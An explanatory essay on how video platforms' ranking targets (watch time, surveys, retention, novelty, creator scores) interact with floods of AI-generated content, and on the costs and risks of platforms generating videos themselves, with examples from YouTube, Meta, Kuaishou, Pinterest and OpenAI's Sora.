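According to YouTube, in 2008 it showed everyone the same popular videos, and few people watched them. It then moved to personal recommendations, which were designed to maximise clicks until 2012. Uploaders responded with thumbnails showing cleavage, or a Wimbledon match when the video showed a fan talking about it in a bedroom. WNYC Studios interviewed Cristos Goodrow, who worked on YouTube's recommendations, about the "Reply Girls", uploaders who exploited the click target with irrelevant videos. Goodrow compared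 the problem to a shop recommending cameras. The shop can recommend the camera most people buy, but its advice would be better if it knew how much customers liked the camera afterwards.

In March 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by watch time. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), the company asked readers whether they remembered the 20 television shows they had flicked past or the ones they had watched to the end. Views fell by almost 20% in a day, and most videos with misleading thumbnails began to disappear, according to Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on why views are a bad metric*. Viewing time rose at once. It then grew by 50% a year, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, though online video was growing quickly anyway.

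The new target covered the whole visit, including whatever people watched after the recommended video. Creators still tried to exploit it. Some shortened their videos so that people would watch a larger percentage, and others lengthened them to gain more watch time. YouTube told both groups that this might backfire.

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's product teams would stop concentrating on relevant content and aim for "more meaningful social interactions" (post reprinted in Fortune, 2018). In a formula that weights user actions, this kind of goal means giving more weight to friends' interactions with each other's posts. Facebook had already begun to show fewer viral videos, and Zuckerberg said its changes had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day, or 5%. An advertising business can therefore choose to reduce viewing time, at least when it is under public pressure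 over harmful content, as Facebook was.

### Asking viewers

People can also watch for hours and regret it. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their time as "valued" only if they give four or five. Most people never answer, so a model predicts the rating they would have given. Staff check the model against answers they kept out of its training. YouTube says it follows no set formula, but a simple way to rank by this target would be

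expected valued watch time = expected minutes × P(4 or 5 stars)

If a ranking score multiplies minutes watched by the chance of a high rating, a video that holds people for six minutes and has a 30% chance scores 1.8. One that holds them for four minutes and has a 70% chance scores 2.8, so it ranks first, though it would rank second on watch time alone. Goodrow said in 2021 that satisfaction mattered most after "responsibility", Tubefilter reports. Todd Beaupré of YouTube was still describing satisfaction surveys as part of the system in 2025, according to Search Engine Journal.

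*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. A small panel under the video asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" once somebody has watched seven seconds or half of it. The panel appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of people who see it respond, so Kuaishou gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. A separate part of the ranking model learns from these answers, because the far more numerous clicks and viewing times would otherwise outweigh them. In a week-long test, satisfied answers rose by 0.9%, watch time by 0.6% and shares by 2.2%.

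Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when older rules inferred from people's behaviour that a video matched their interests, they agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. Facebook now modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

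Both companies could adopt the survey without losing any viewing time, so neither result shows what they would do if raising satisfaction reduced viewing time.

### YouTube's question about slop

On 17 March 2026 YouTube began asking some viewers to rate how much a video feels like "AI slop", from "not at all" to "extremely", according to Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop*. The Daily Dot's *YouTube’s new prompt asking “does this feel like AI slop?” raises questions* (2026) reports that the prompt sometimes replaces a question about whether a video was relevant to a search.

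People are the best judges of their own satisfaction, but the new question also asks them to guess how a video was made, which most listeners in the Deezer survey couldn't do for music. A convincing AI-generated doctor might score well and a hand-made slideshow badly, the sort of error that worries the faceless creators Constantin writes about. Corsetti (2026), in *YouTube now asks viewers to detect generative AI slop when rating videos*, adds that a channel's supporters may hesitate to flag it. Some critics suspect that Google will use the answers to train video generators whose output is harder to detect.

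If people answer as rarely as on Kuaishou, a video needs 10,000 views to get one response, and most new uploads never get that many views. The 16 channels that YouTube closed in January averaged about 290 million views, enough for some 29,000 answers each. The survey could therefore identify large slop channels fairly reliably. For new uploads, YouTube would need a model to predict the answers, and the results would be subject to errors from both the viewers and the model.

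### What a flood does to an engagement target

Every target a ranking system maximises overrates some items. When those items were expensive to make, there were few of them, so the error did viewers little harm. Suppose a feed with 100 places ranks by viewing time. People watch ordinary videos for 60 seconds, and 70% are satisfied. They watch an AI-generated shock video for 66 seconds because they are waiting to see what happens, but only 30% are satisfied. The feed will choose shock videos over ordinary ones whenever they are available, even if they fill all 100 places.

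| Shock videos available | Average viewing time | Viewers satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 60.3 seconds | 68% |
| 50 | 63 seconds | 50% |
| 100 | 66 seconds | 30% |

The error in the ranking target is the same in every row, and only the supply of content changes. Viewing time, the metric the company tracks, rises by 9% while satisfaction falls by more than half.

Creators have a reason to move down the table, as the equilibrium models of clickbait also predict. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* describes a Pakistani channel that used to show real footage on subjects such as poverty and drew millions of views. It now also posts AI-generated videos of floods, which reach many more people.

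An ordinary experiment can miss this damage. Platforms test a ranking change by applying it to some users and comparing them with others, but both groups see videos from the same pool of uploads, a problem that Gudmundsson and colleagues had to work around at Pinterest. If a new weight leads creators to make shock videos, those videos reach both groups. And while only 5% of users get the new ranking, creators have hardly any reason to respond to it, so the harm begins after the company has adopted the change.

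### Why platforms wanted more uploads

*The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, measured how a feed affects people's willingness to upload. The experiment ran on a large short-video platform, which the paper calls Platform V. Its managers randomly picked 15% of the top 0.3% of creators by follower count. For eight days in January 2021, the platform left these creators' videos out of the recommendations for a tenth of users, while another tenth got the usual feed. The researchers then compared 100,000 people who had both watched and uploaded videos in the previous month.

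The creators recommended to the first group were about a quarter less popular. People in that group watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more videos than the other group. Their uploads drew about as much engagement over the next two years as the other group's, so quality doesn't seem to have dropped. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons: people who watch less have more time to film, and people who see less famous creators may think they could succeed too. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it ran for eight days, too short to show whether the effect lasts.

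People like those in the sample produce about 90% of the platform's videos but account for only 30% of its viewing. If the platform made the change for them alone, it would lose about 0.4% of all viewing and gain about 2.4% in uploads. This benefits the platform if a 1% rise in uploads is worth more than 0.17% of viewing. Using a model fitted to the data, Zeng and colleagues find that the platform would do best to recommend less popular creators to several groups of users. But this depends on the value of an extra upload, which changes when videos become cheap to make.

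When someone had to film every video, a platform short of new material could reasonably give up some viewing time to get more. Uploads to Deezer grew by 70% in 15 months, and at that pace they rise by 2.4% in about three weeks without any encouragement. Extra uploads may even do harm. In Ershov's 2021 model of Android games, 1% more equally appealing games made a category about 0.1% less valuable, because crowding outweighed variety. If that held for a feed, the platform shouldn't give up any viewing time for more uploads. A platform that can generate items itself has even less need for other people to upload more.

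Two reasons to reward uploading remain. First, Zeng and colleagues note that posting can build friendships and a sense of community, which may keep people on the platform. A friend's holiday video can do this, but a stranger's generated clip can't. Second, new items are valuable because they are new. Pinterest's 2025 comparison of users with and without access to new content found 18.5% more shopping visits among those who had it, and about a fifth of that gain for other visits in North America. Facebook now shows 50% more Reels posted the same day, according to Neowin's *Meta updates Facebook Reels with new recommendations engine and other features*. These are good reasons to help ordinary people post and to find good new items quickly, but poor reasons to reward an account for uploading 20 videos a day.

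### Long-term retention

A platform could try to maximise the number of times people come back. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, write the ideal version for one Pinterest user as

J = E[Σₜ γᵗ × Rₜ]

Rₜ is 1 if the user returns and is active within a set period after recommendation t, and 0 otherwise. γ, which is at most 1, makes later returns count for less, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. But if a user sees 300 images on Monday and returns on Thursday, the return doesn't show which image led to it.

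Pinterest's engineers looked for earlier signs that users would return. They studied people who had been active on no more than one day a week, comparing those who became regular users with those who didn't. Saving images and exploring a subject in depth predicted a return. Clicking on images did too, but after the engineers controlled for how many images a person had seen, it predicted a lower chance of returning. The ranking models now reward saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same visit, and penalise images that people open for under a second. These findings are correlations, and keener users may simply save more.

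In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) changed another Pinterest score to include the probability that a person saves an image and looks at it again within a week. In a two-month test on 24 million users, the number of active users rose by 0.1%. Most other live results are smaller. *DrEM* (2026) tests a way to make a short-video ranking less sensitive to noisy predictions, and *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey at Meta about whether people intend to return.

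| Live test | Length | Change in people returning | Another change in the same test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | 7 days | +0.042% | Watch time +0.56% |
| *DrEM* | 7 days | +0.017% | Video views +0.69% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | 14 days | +0.030% | Likes +0.17% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Two months | +0.1% | – |

The tests define "returning" differently, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. In the Meta test, the margin of error was 0.026, nearly as large as the effect. Retention barely changes in a short test, so a company that ranks for retention in practice ranks by a stand-in, such as saves.

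Ranking by saves and return visits would benefit makers of recipes, sewing patterns and serials. It would also benefit makers of compulsive content, because people return to things they wish they could stop watching. Creators can game these measures by asking viewers to save a post or by cutting a story into ten parts.

### Stated satisfaction

Bakhshi and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the app for more posts like the one they had just seen. Their answers improved a model's prediction of who would be back the next day, from 78% to 83% accuracy. Asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference. The researchers then trained a model to predict p, the probability of a positive answer, and adjusted the ranking score in this way:

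- above 0.76, add a fixed boost
- below 0.38, subtract an amount proportional to 0.38 − p
- in between, change nothing

Reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%.

The main advantage of surveys over likes is that uploaders can't easily manipulate them, because they appear on randomly chosen views. But a new video has no survey answers yet, so its score depends on a prediction based partly on likes, skips and comments, which uploaders can still manipulate, though with less effect. Survey answers also need correcting for bias, because the people who respond differ from those who don't. Meta says its survey-based ranking spreads more niche work and fewer generic hits, so specialists probably gain and makers of broadly popular clips probably lose.

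### Novelty

A flood of similar videos makes it more useful to ask whether a viewer has already seen something like the new one. The usual approach subtracts a penalty from the score:

new score = score − λ × (similarity to the most similar item the user recently saw)

Taobao's 15-day category rule is a cruder measure, and only 6.2% of the videos people saw passed it. Fan and colleagues report that Taobao's method of recycling high-scoring videos raised the variety of what people saw by 8.5%.

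Novelty is often hard to justify inside a company because promoting it can reduce use. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), a randomised experiment on Spotify, found that more personal recommendations raised use but narrowed what each listener played. At Pinterest, earlier attempts to force diversity cut clicks and saves by more than 1%. The harm from doing nothing may build up slowly. In the simulations in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), each person's range kept shrinking as the software retrained on choices it had influenced. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes a gentler method tested at YouTube, which estimates whether a person wants something new or familiar at that moment and adjusts the mix.

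A novelty term would hurt channels that post one template over and over, and help people who make unusual things. It wouldn't stop a mass producer who can generate something for every category. That producer could even learn from a similarity penalty how different the next video has to be.

### Credit to the creator

Ranking each item separately rewards people for buying many lottery tickets. Suppose one creator uploads a single video that 40% of viewers like, and another uploads 100 that 20% like. Each video gets ten trial viewers. The single video will get about four likes, but there is a 96% chance that at least one of the hundred gets five or more, purely by luck. A platform could instead score the creator:

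creator score = satisfied trial views on all uploads / all trial views used

The mass producer now has about 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, and luck has averaged out. The platform has to keep a record of the failures so that deleting them doesn't improve the score. People could still start a new account for every batch, which brings back the problem of identity.

A more ambitious version also counts a recommendation's effect on the creator, such as encouraging a promising beginner to continue. Zeng and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a live test, though it measured how seeing other people's videos affects a viewer's own uploading, not how creators respond to being recommended. Gudmundsson and colleagues name long-term creator value as a future aim at Pinterest. Either version favours people who make a few good things. Scoring creators by their average also discourages experiments, since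 a comedian who tries something strange risks lowering their score.

### Provenance

Deezer and Snapchat treat the origin of an item as a rule. The general form is

new score = score × (1 − d × q)

where q is the probability that AI made the item and d is the size of the penalty. Complete exclusion is d = 1 above some value of q. A small d does little to somebody whose items cost ten cents.

A ranking model can also take an item's provenance as an input. It then learns how each person responds to AI-generated work, and shows less of it to people who skip it and more to people who enjoy it. Users don't have to find a setting, as they do with Pinterest's filter.

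Uploaders would strip the records or add a recorded voice. Creators who can prove how they work would gain, and people wrongly flagged by a detector would lose. Careful users of AI would do better under the learned version than under a rule, because viewers who like their videos would keep getting them.

### Quality scores from language models

YouTube already uses a slower version of this. Human evaluators judge whether a video delivers what it promises, what expertise it needs and what reputation the speaker has. A model trained on their judgments extends them to the rest of the site. In 2019, YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, such as flat-Earth claims, and non-subscribers' viewing of them through recommendations fell by 70% in the United States. An earlier demotion of tabloid-style content raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, so demoting low-quality content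 doesn't always reduce viewing.

A language model could answer the evaluators' questions for every upload before anyone sees it:

quality score = Σ (weight of question) × (model's rating on that question)

Showing a video to 100 trial viewers uses views worth about 50 cents. If a rating cost one cent, it would cost a fiftieth as much, and the saving would justify even a fairly inaccurate filter.

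However, creators can use similar models. Someone can ask one to rate 50 drafts, post the best and repeat until the ratings stop improving, learning what the model rates highly. People who write conventional, well-organised scripts would gain, whether or not they use AI. Someone with an odd voice or a poor microphone would lose, and might never reach the viewers whose reactions could have outweighed the model's rating.

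### Written instructions

Likes can mislead the software about what people want. Meta found that users sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer posts of that kind. Its "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons temporarily raise or lower the score of a reel and others like it, according to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023). With a language model, a person could instead write "more woodworking, nothing with a synthetic voice". The software might then calculate

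new score = score + Σₖ mₖ × match(item, instruction k)

where match is the model's judgment, from 0 to 1, of how well the item fits, and mₖ is positive for "more" and negative for "less".

Users' instructions about how content was made would work only as well as the provenance data behind them, because uploaders would soon add "hand-made" and "real voice" to their descriptions. People with definite tastes would benefit from being able to write instructions, and so would the small creators who serve them. Most users probably wouldn't write any, so the default ranking would still decide most of what people see.

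### Forecasts to the end of 2028

These forecasts are inferences, and the probabilities are rough judgments. Companies publish plans more often than forecasts. For example, Pinterest intends to add creator value to its targets, and Meta is exploring language models and more detailed descriptions of users.

All the forecasts face the objection that people watch AI-generated videos and advertisers pay for those views. South Korea's slop channels alone drew billions of views, and YouTube's chief executive reported that more than a million channels used its AI tools in a single month (Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026)). In the shock-video example, the platform earns about 9% more from each visit. It loses money only if people cut their visits by more than about 8%, a drop that could take years and would be hard to trace to the ranking.

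The largest video feeds will probably give more weight to predicted survey answers, but companies will still choose which ranking changes to keep based on viewing time (80% confidence). Using surveys has raised both satisfaction and viewing time at Kuaishou and Facebook, so it is easy to adopt. The best argument that a company might accept less viewing for more satisfaction is Facebook's loss of 50 million hours a day. This forecast is wrong if a large platform keeps a change for a year that raises satisfaction and lowers total viewing.

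There is a 65% chance that at least one of YouTube, TikTok and Instagram will say publicly that accounts which upload heavily get fewer trial views per item. Each extra upload is worth less than it was, but a trial view takes as much of viewers' time as before. The main reasons for doubt are that platforms compete for creators and promote their own AI tools. Michigan Public (2025) reported that YouTube was encouraging creators to generate backgrounds with AI while it tightened its rule on mass-produced videos. Signs of the change would include new guidance for creators or a measured fall in first-day views for accounts that post many times a day.

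Ranking systems will probably (70%) give more weight to a creator's record relative to the merits of each item. Averages over many uploads are easy to compute and hard to fake without new accounts. X's boost for small accounts and the growth in Pinterest's successful providers are both evidence against this forecast. Researchers could test it by using donated viewing histories to track the share of views that goes to accounts less than three months old. A steady fall in that share, beyond what the growth in poor uploads explains, would support the forecast.

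Language models will choose which uploads get tested, and viewers will still decide the order at the top of the feed (75% likely), because having a model rate an upload costs far less than showing it to 100 viewers. This forecast will be wrong if creators learn to satisfy the models so quickly that the ratings stop predicting anything. A platform could help settle the question by publishing the share of uploads its model rejected and the share of good uploads it rejected by mistake.

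There is an 80% chance that YouTube and TikTok will not exclude all labelled AI videos from recommendations by default. Advertising income supports this forecast, and Snapchat's decision is the strongest evidence against it. Advertisers could also push the platforms towards exclusion, since 64% of consumers in a DoubleVerify survey cited by EMARKETER said nearby content affects how they see an ad. The forecast would be wrong if either company announced such an exclusion. If both prefer to penalise slop regardless of how it was made, their published rules will mention repetition and viewer complaints more often than AI.

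## Platforms that generate the content themselves

A recommender system that chooses among uploads can show people only what somebody has already made. A platform with its own image or video model can also turn its data about a viewer into a prompt and generate an item to match, either at the viewer's request or automatically, as the next item in the feed. Mark Zuckerberg described this plan in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Instagram and Facebook already draw on posts from friends and strangers, and he expects Meta's new models to add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content".

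Part of the machinery already runs. A language model labels every public post in Instagram's Feed and Reels by topic, tone and other features. If somebody keeps finishing calm videos about the sea, those labels could become the prompt for a new one. Making it pays only if

value of the new item − value of the best existing item > cost of making it

where value means what the platform expects to earn by showing the item. Instagram has billions of posts, so the best existing one is usually a good match, and the new item has to beat that one, not an average video. Generation has the most to add where the catalogue is thin, for example in a language with few creators, or for a birthday song with a child's name in it.

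### Tools for people who upload

With most of what platforms have launched, a person still chooses the subject. YouTube has built video generation into Shorts and counts a million channels using its AI tools, but that figure doesn't show how many people watched the results. Meta released an image model, Muse Image, in July 2026. It powers more than 30 effects in Meta's apps and is free for "everyday creation", while subscribers can use it more, according to Axios' *Meta's AI catch-up effort gets a new look* (2026). Spotify took a smaller step in 2023 with its DJ feature, in which a synthetic voice introduces songs picked for the listener.

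With these tools the platform pays for the computing and still owes the creator a share if the content earns money, so each view costs it more than a view of an ordinary upload. Companies presumably accept this because the tools keep people in the app and help sell subscriptions and advertising. Meta says that more than 9 million small businesses use at least one of its AI tools for making ads.

### Vibes and Sora

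Meta launched Vibes, a feed in which every video is AI-generated, inside its Meta AI app in September 2025. The app's daily users rose from about 775,000 to 2.7 million in the four weeks to 17 October, according to a Similarweb estimate in Tom's Guide's *Meta AI’s mobile app just crossed 2 million daily users*. That estimate includes people who opened the app only for the chatbot. Meta's managers said that retention looked good and that people were creating ten times as much media in the app, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. Media creation would jump like that after the app added a video generator even if most people tried it only once.

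By February 2026 Meta was testing a separate Vibes app. It said the feed had performed well but wouldn't share numbers, according to TechCrunch's *Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos*. The best outside estimate, AppGoblin's *Vibes* from the second half of 2026, gives the Android version 1.4 million installs and 136,000 monthly users. That leaves out iPhone users and people who watch Vibes inside Meta AI, but it is small next to the 3.6 billion people who use at least one of Meta's apps every day. Nobody mentioned Vibes by name on Meta's July results call. Zuckerberg opened the next call with Muse, a personal agent that more than 10 million people had set up in a month and a half, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

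OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its Sora app in the same month as Vibes. People could put themselves into short AI videos and share them in a feed. The app topped Apple's download chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Monthly downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025 and fell to 1.1 million in February. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Ubergizmo (2026) reports that in-app purchases had brought in a total of $2.1 million.

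Sora cost about $1 million a day to run while its users fell from about a million to 500,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. All the purchases ever made in the app would therefore have covered about two days. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* puts the cost of a ten-second clip at roughly $1.30, or 40 minutes on a graphics processor. At that price, $1 million buys about 770,000 clips a day, or one and a half per user. (Sacra's own figure for total spending, $15 million a day, would mean 23 per user, which is hard to believe for the final months.)

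This points to a weakness in any feed whose viewers also make the videos:

average views per clip = clips watched per user / clips made per user

If each Sora user watched 100 clips a day and made one and a half, the average clip would get about 65 views. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* uses an old rule of thumb that 90% of users watch, 9% edit and share, and 1% create. It argues that Meta aimed at the watchers, OpenAI at the sharers and YouTube at the creators. If only 1% of users made clips, at ten a day each, the average clip would get 1,000 views. A feed for watchers therefore costs much less per view, but its AI clips have to be good enough to interest people who didn't have the fun of making them.

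### What a generated view costs

Meta's apps took in $59.4 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, or about 18 cents per daily user per day. If each person spends an hour a day in the apps, ten seconds of viewing earns about 0.05 cents. A platform earning that much and paying creators YouTube's 55% would pay 0.028 cents for each view of an uploaded ten-second clip. A generated clip costs nothing per view, but the computing to make it costs money before anyone sees it.

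Uploads also bring things that generated clips don't. Viewers follow a creator and come back for the next video, and the video itself is new material for training models. The number of views at which a generated clip becomes cheaper than an uploaded one is

C / (s × r − v)

where C is the cost of making the clip, s is the creator's share, r is the advertising revenue per view, and v is what the following and the training data are worth to the platform per view.

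| Cost of a ten-second clip | Break-even views if v is zero | Break-even views if v is half the creator's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.30 | 4,700 | 9,400 |
| 13 cents | 470 | 940 |
| 1.3 cents | 47 | 94 |

The first row uses Sacra's estimate for Sora, and newer models may already be cheaper. A clip made for a single viewer would have to cost less than 0.028 cents, about 1/4,700 of that estimate. Meta expects to make its Muse agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If video costs fell tenfold every year, they would reach 0.028 cents per clip in a little under four years.

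These calculations leave out the clips that fail. If only one generated clip in twenty finds an audience, each successful clip costs $26 at Sora's price, not counting the views used to test the clips. The calculations also include only the cost of running a processor, not the profit it could make from other work. Zuckerberg said in July that there is "nowhere near enough compute" and that other companies were offering a premium for Meta's. Sacra reports that OpenAI was moving its processors to coding products and business customers.

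The largest problem with the comparison is that most uploads earn their creators little or nothing, so replacing one saves the platform almost nothing. A platform could save the 55% creator share only by replacing creators who qualify for it, and those creators have followers.

The better business case is extra viewing. If a generated clip keeps someone in the app ten seconds longer, the platform earns the full 0.05 cents and needs about 2,600 such views to recover $1.30. Zuckerberg made this kind of argument when he promised services that are "more useful and engaging", not savings on payments to creators.

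Once a clip exists, though, the platform has a reason to favour it, because it keeps 0.05 cents from a view of its own clip but only 0.023 cents from a view of a paid creator's. Its own clip would be as profitable as the creator's with only 45% as much advertising revenue. If the platform ranked clips by its own income, it would therefore put some of its own above uploads that people like better, and creators would lose exposure for a reason unrelated to quality.

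### Covers and advertisements

A platform can also generate only a video's cover, with a different version for each viewer or group of viewers. Google's live testing of still frames as covers raised satisfied clicks by 1.72%. If a generated cover raised viewing by the same amount, and the platform kept 45% of the $5 a video brings in per thousand views, the platform would earn about 4 cents more per thousand viewers. A cover shared by a thousand similar viewers could therefore cost up to 4 cents to generate, but a cover for one viewer would have to cost less than 0.004 cents. Covers for groups will probably become profitable long before covers for individuals.

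Generated content is further along in advertising, because a sale is worth much more than ten seconds of viewing and the advertiser supplies the facts about the product. Use of Meta's image generator for ads more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026. But the gains Meta reported on Facebook, 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want), came from models that better predict which ad to show. Meta did not compare the performance of generated images with that of other images.

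### Attachment to people

Many people expect audiences to limit the spread of AI-generated content because viewers care who made a video. TheWrap's *Will AI Slop Kill the Creator Economy?* argues that people watch online creators for authenticity, new information and opinions. It predicts that AI will displace fashion models and brand spokespeople, whose connection with the audience is shallow, but that most creators will survive. The essay offers no data. Hutchinson concludes from platforms' recent restrictions on AI content that they overestimated audiences' enthusiasm for it, though advertisers and regulators have also pressed for them.

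Sora mostly shows that people didn't want a separate place for AI videos, so it is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. Sacra notes that people watched such videos on Instagram and TikTok, where clips made with Sora also spread. The South Korean slop channels' billions of views also suggest that people will watch AI videos on existing platforms. Viewers can become attached to invented characters too. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, mentions the spread of AI-animated dramas about cruel and messy fruit.

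Meta seems to assume that deception bothers people more than AI does. On 2 December 2026 it announced that Instagram and Facebook will limit the reach of unlabeled realistic AI content and stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts. Because the rule covers only realistic content, the fruit dramas don't need a label.

The attachment argument is probably right about musicians and presenters with a following. It is much weaker for clips that a feed plays from creators the viewer doesn't know, and a platform would start by generating those.

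### Who would make the training data

A platform that generates content still depends on people who keep making things. Zhang (2024), in *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms*, models a market in which AI supplies unlimited content at almost no cost, and concludes that supply exceeds demand and the usual equilibrium disappears. The equilibrium doesn't disappear, because AI producers will make only as much as people take at the market price. But the model does show that free AI content reduces human work. Suppose people supply 20 + 2p items at a price p, and demand is 100 − 3p. Without AI, the price is 16 and people make 52 items. With free AI content, the price falls to zero, AI supplies 80 items, and people make only the 20 they would make for nothing.

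In the model by Yao and colleagues, AI output on a topic is proportional to the amount of human work raised to the power b. If human work fell from 52 to 20, AI output would fall by 38% when b is 0.5 but only by 9% when b is 0.1. Nobody has measured b for a real platform.

A trained model can produce watercolours of dogs without new data, but it can't cover last night's match or a new dance. More than half of the recommended posts in Instagram's Feed are now less than a day old, over twice the share a year earlier, so a feed may need fresh human material more than a picture library does. People will also keep posting for friends and for fun, but a model trained on those posts would learn much more about holidays than about how to edit a documentary.

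Each company also has too little reason to protect the supply of work it trains on. If a platform's generated clips drive out some film-makers, every company that trains on their work loses, while the platform keeps all the savings. In the dissertation *Economics of Content Creation with Generative AI*, Taitler (2026) models competition between generative AI and the businesses around it and looks for rules that leave society better off.

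A made-up example shows why rules might be needed. Suppose a question-and-answer site is worth 10 to each user as long as everybody contributes, and an AI model trained on it is worth 12. Everyone switches to the model, so nobody answers new questions. A year later the model is out of date and worth 7, while the deserted site is worth nothing. Each person chose the better option each time, but all of them ended up worse off. Paying contributors could prevent this, but the site would have no money to pay them once its visitors had left.

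### Faces and characters

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but that protection may not cover videos made by a platform's own model. Sora's users quickly filled the app with deepfakes of celebrities and historical figures, and OpenAI ran into copyright trouble. Disney, which had agreed in December 2025 to license its characters for Sora, withdrew when the app closed, according to Android Authority.

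Meta had a similar but smaller problem in July 2026. Its Muse Image model let people generate pictures of others by mentioning their public Instagram accounts, and account holders were included by default. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the talent agency CAA objected, and Meta withdrew the feature within three days, according to *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026). The model stayed in use.

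Licences and consent can remove much of this risk, but their price adds to C, the cost of making a clip. A platform that generates cartoon fruit avoids most of the risk. Personalised videos with famous faces or characters would need permission from the rights holders, who could ask for a share of the revenue, much as creators do now.
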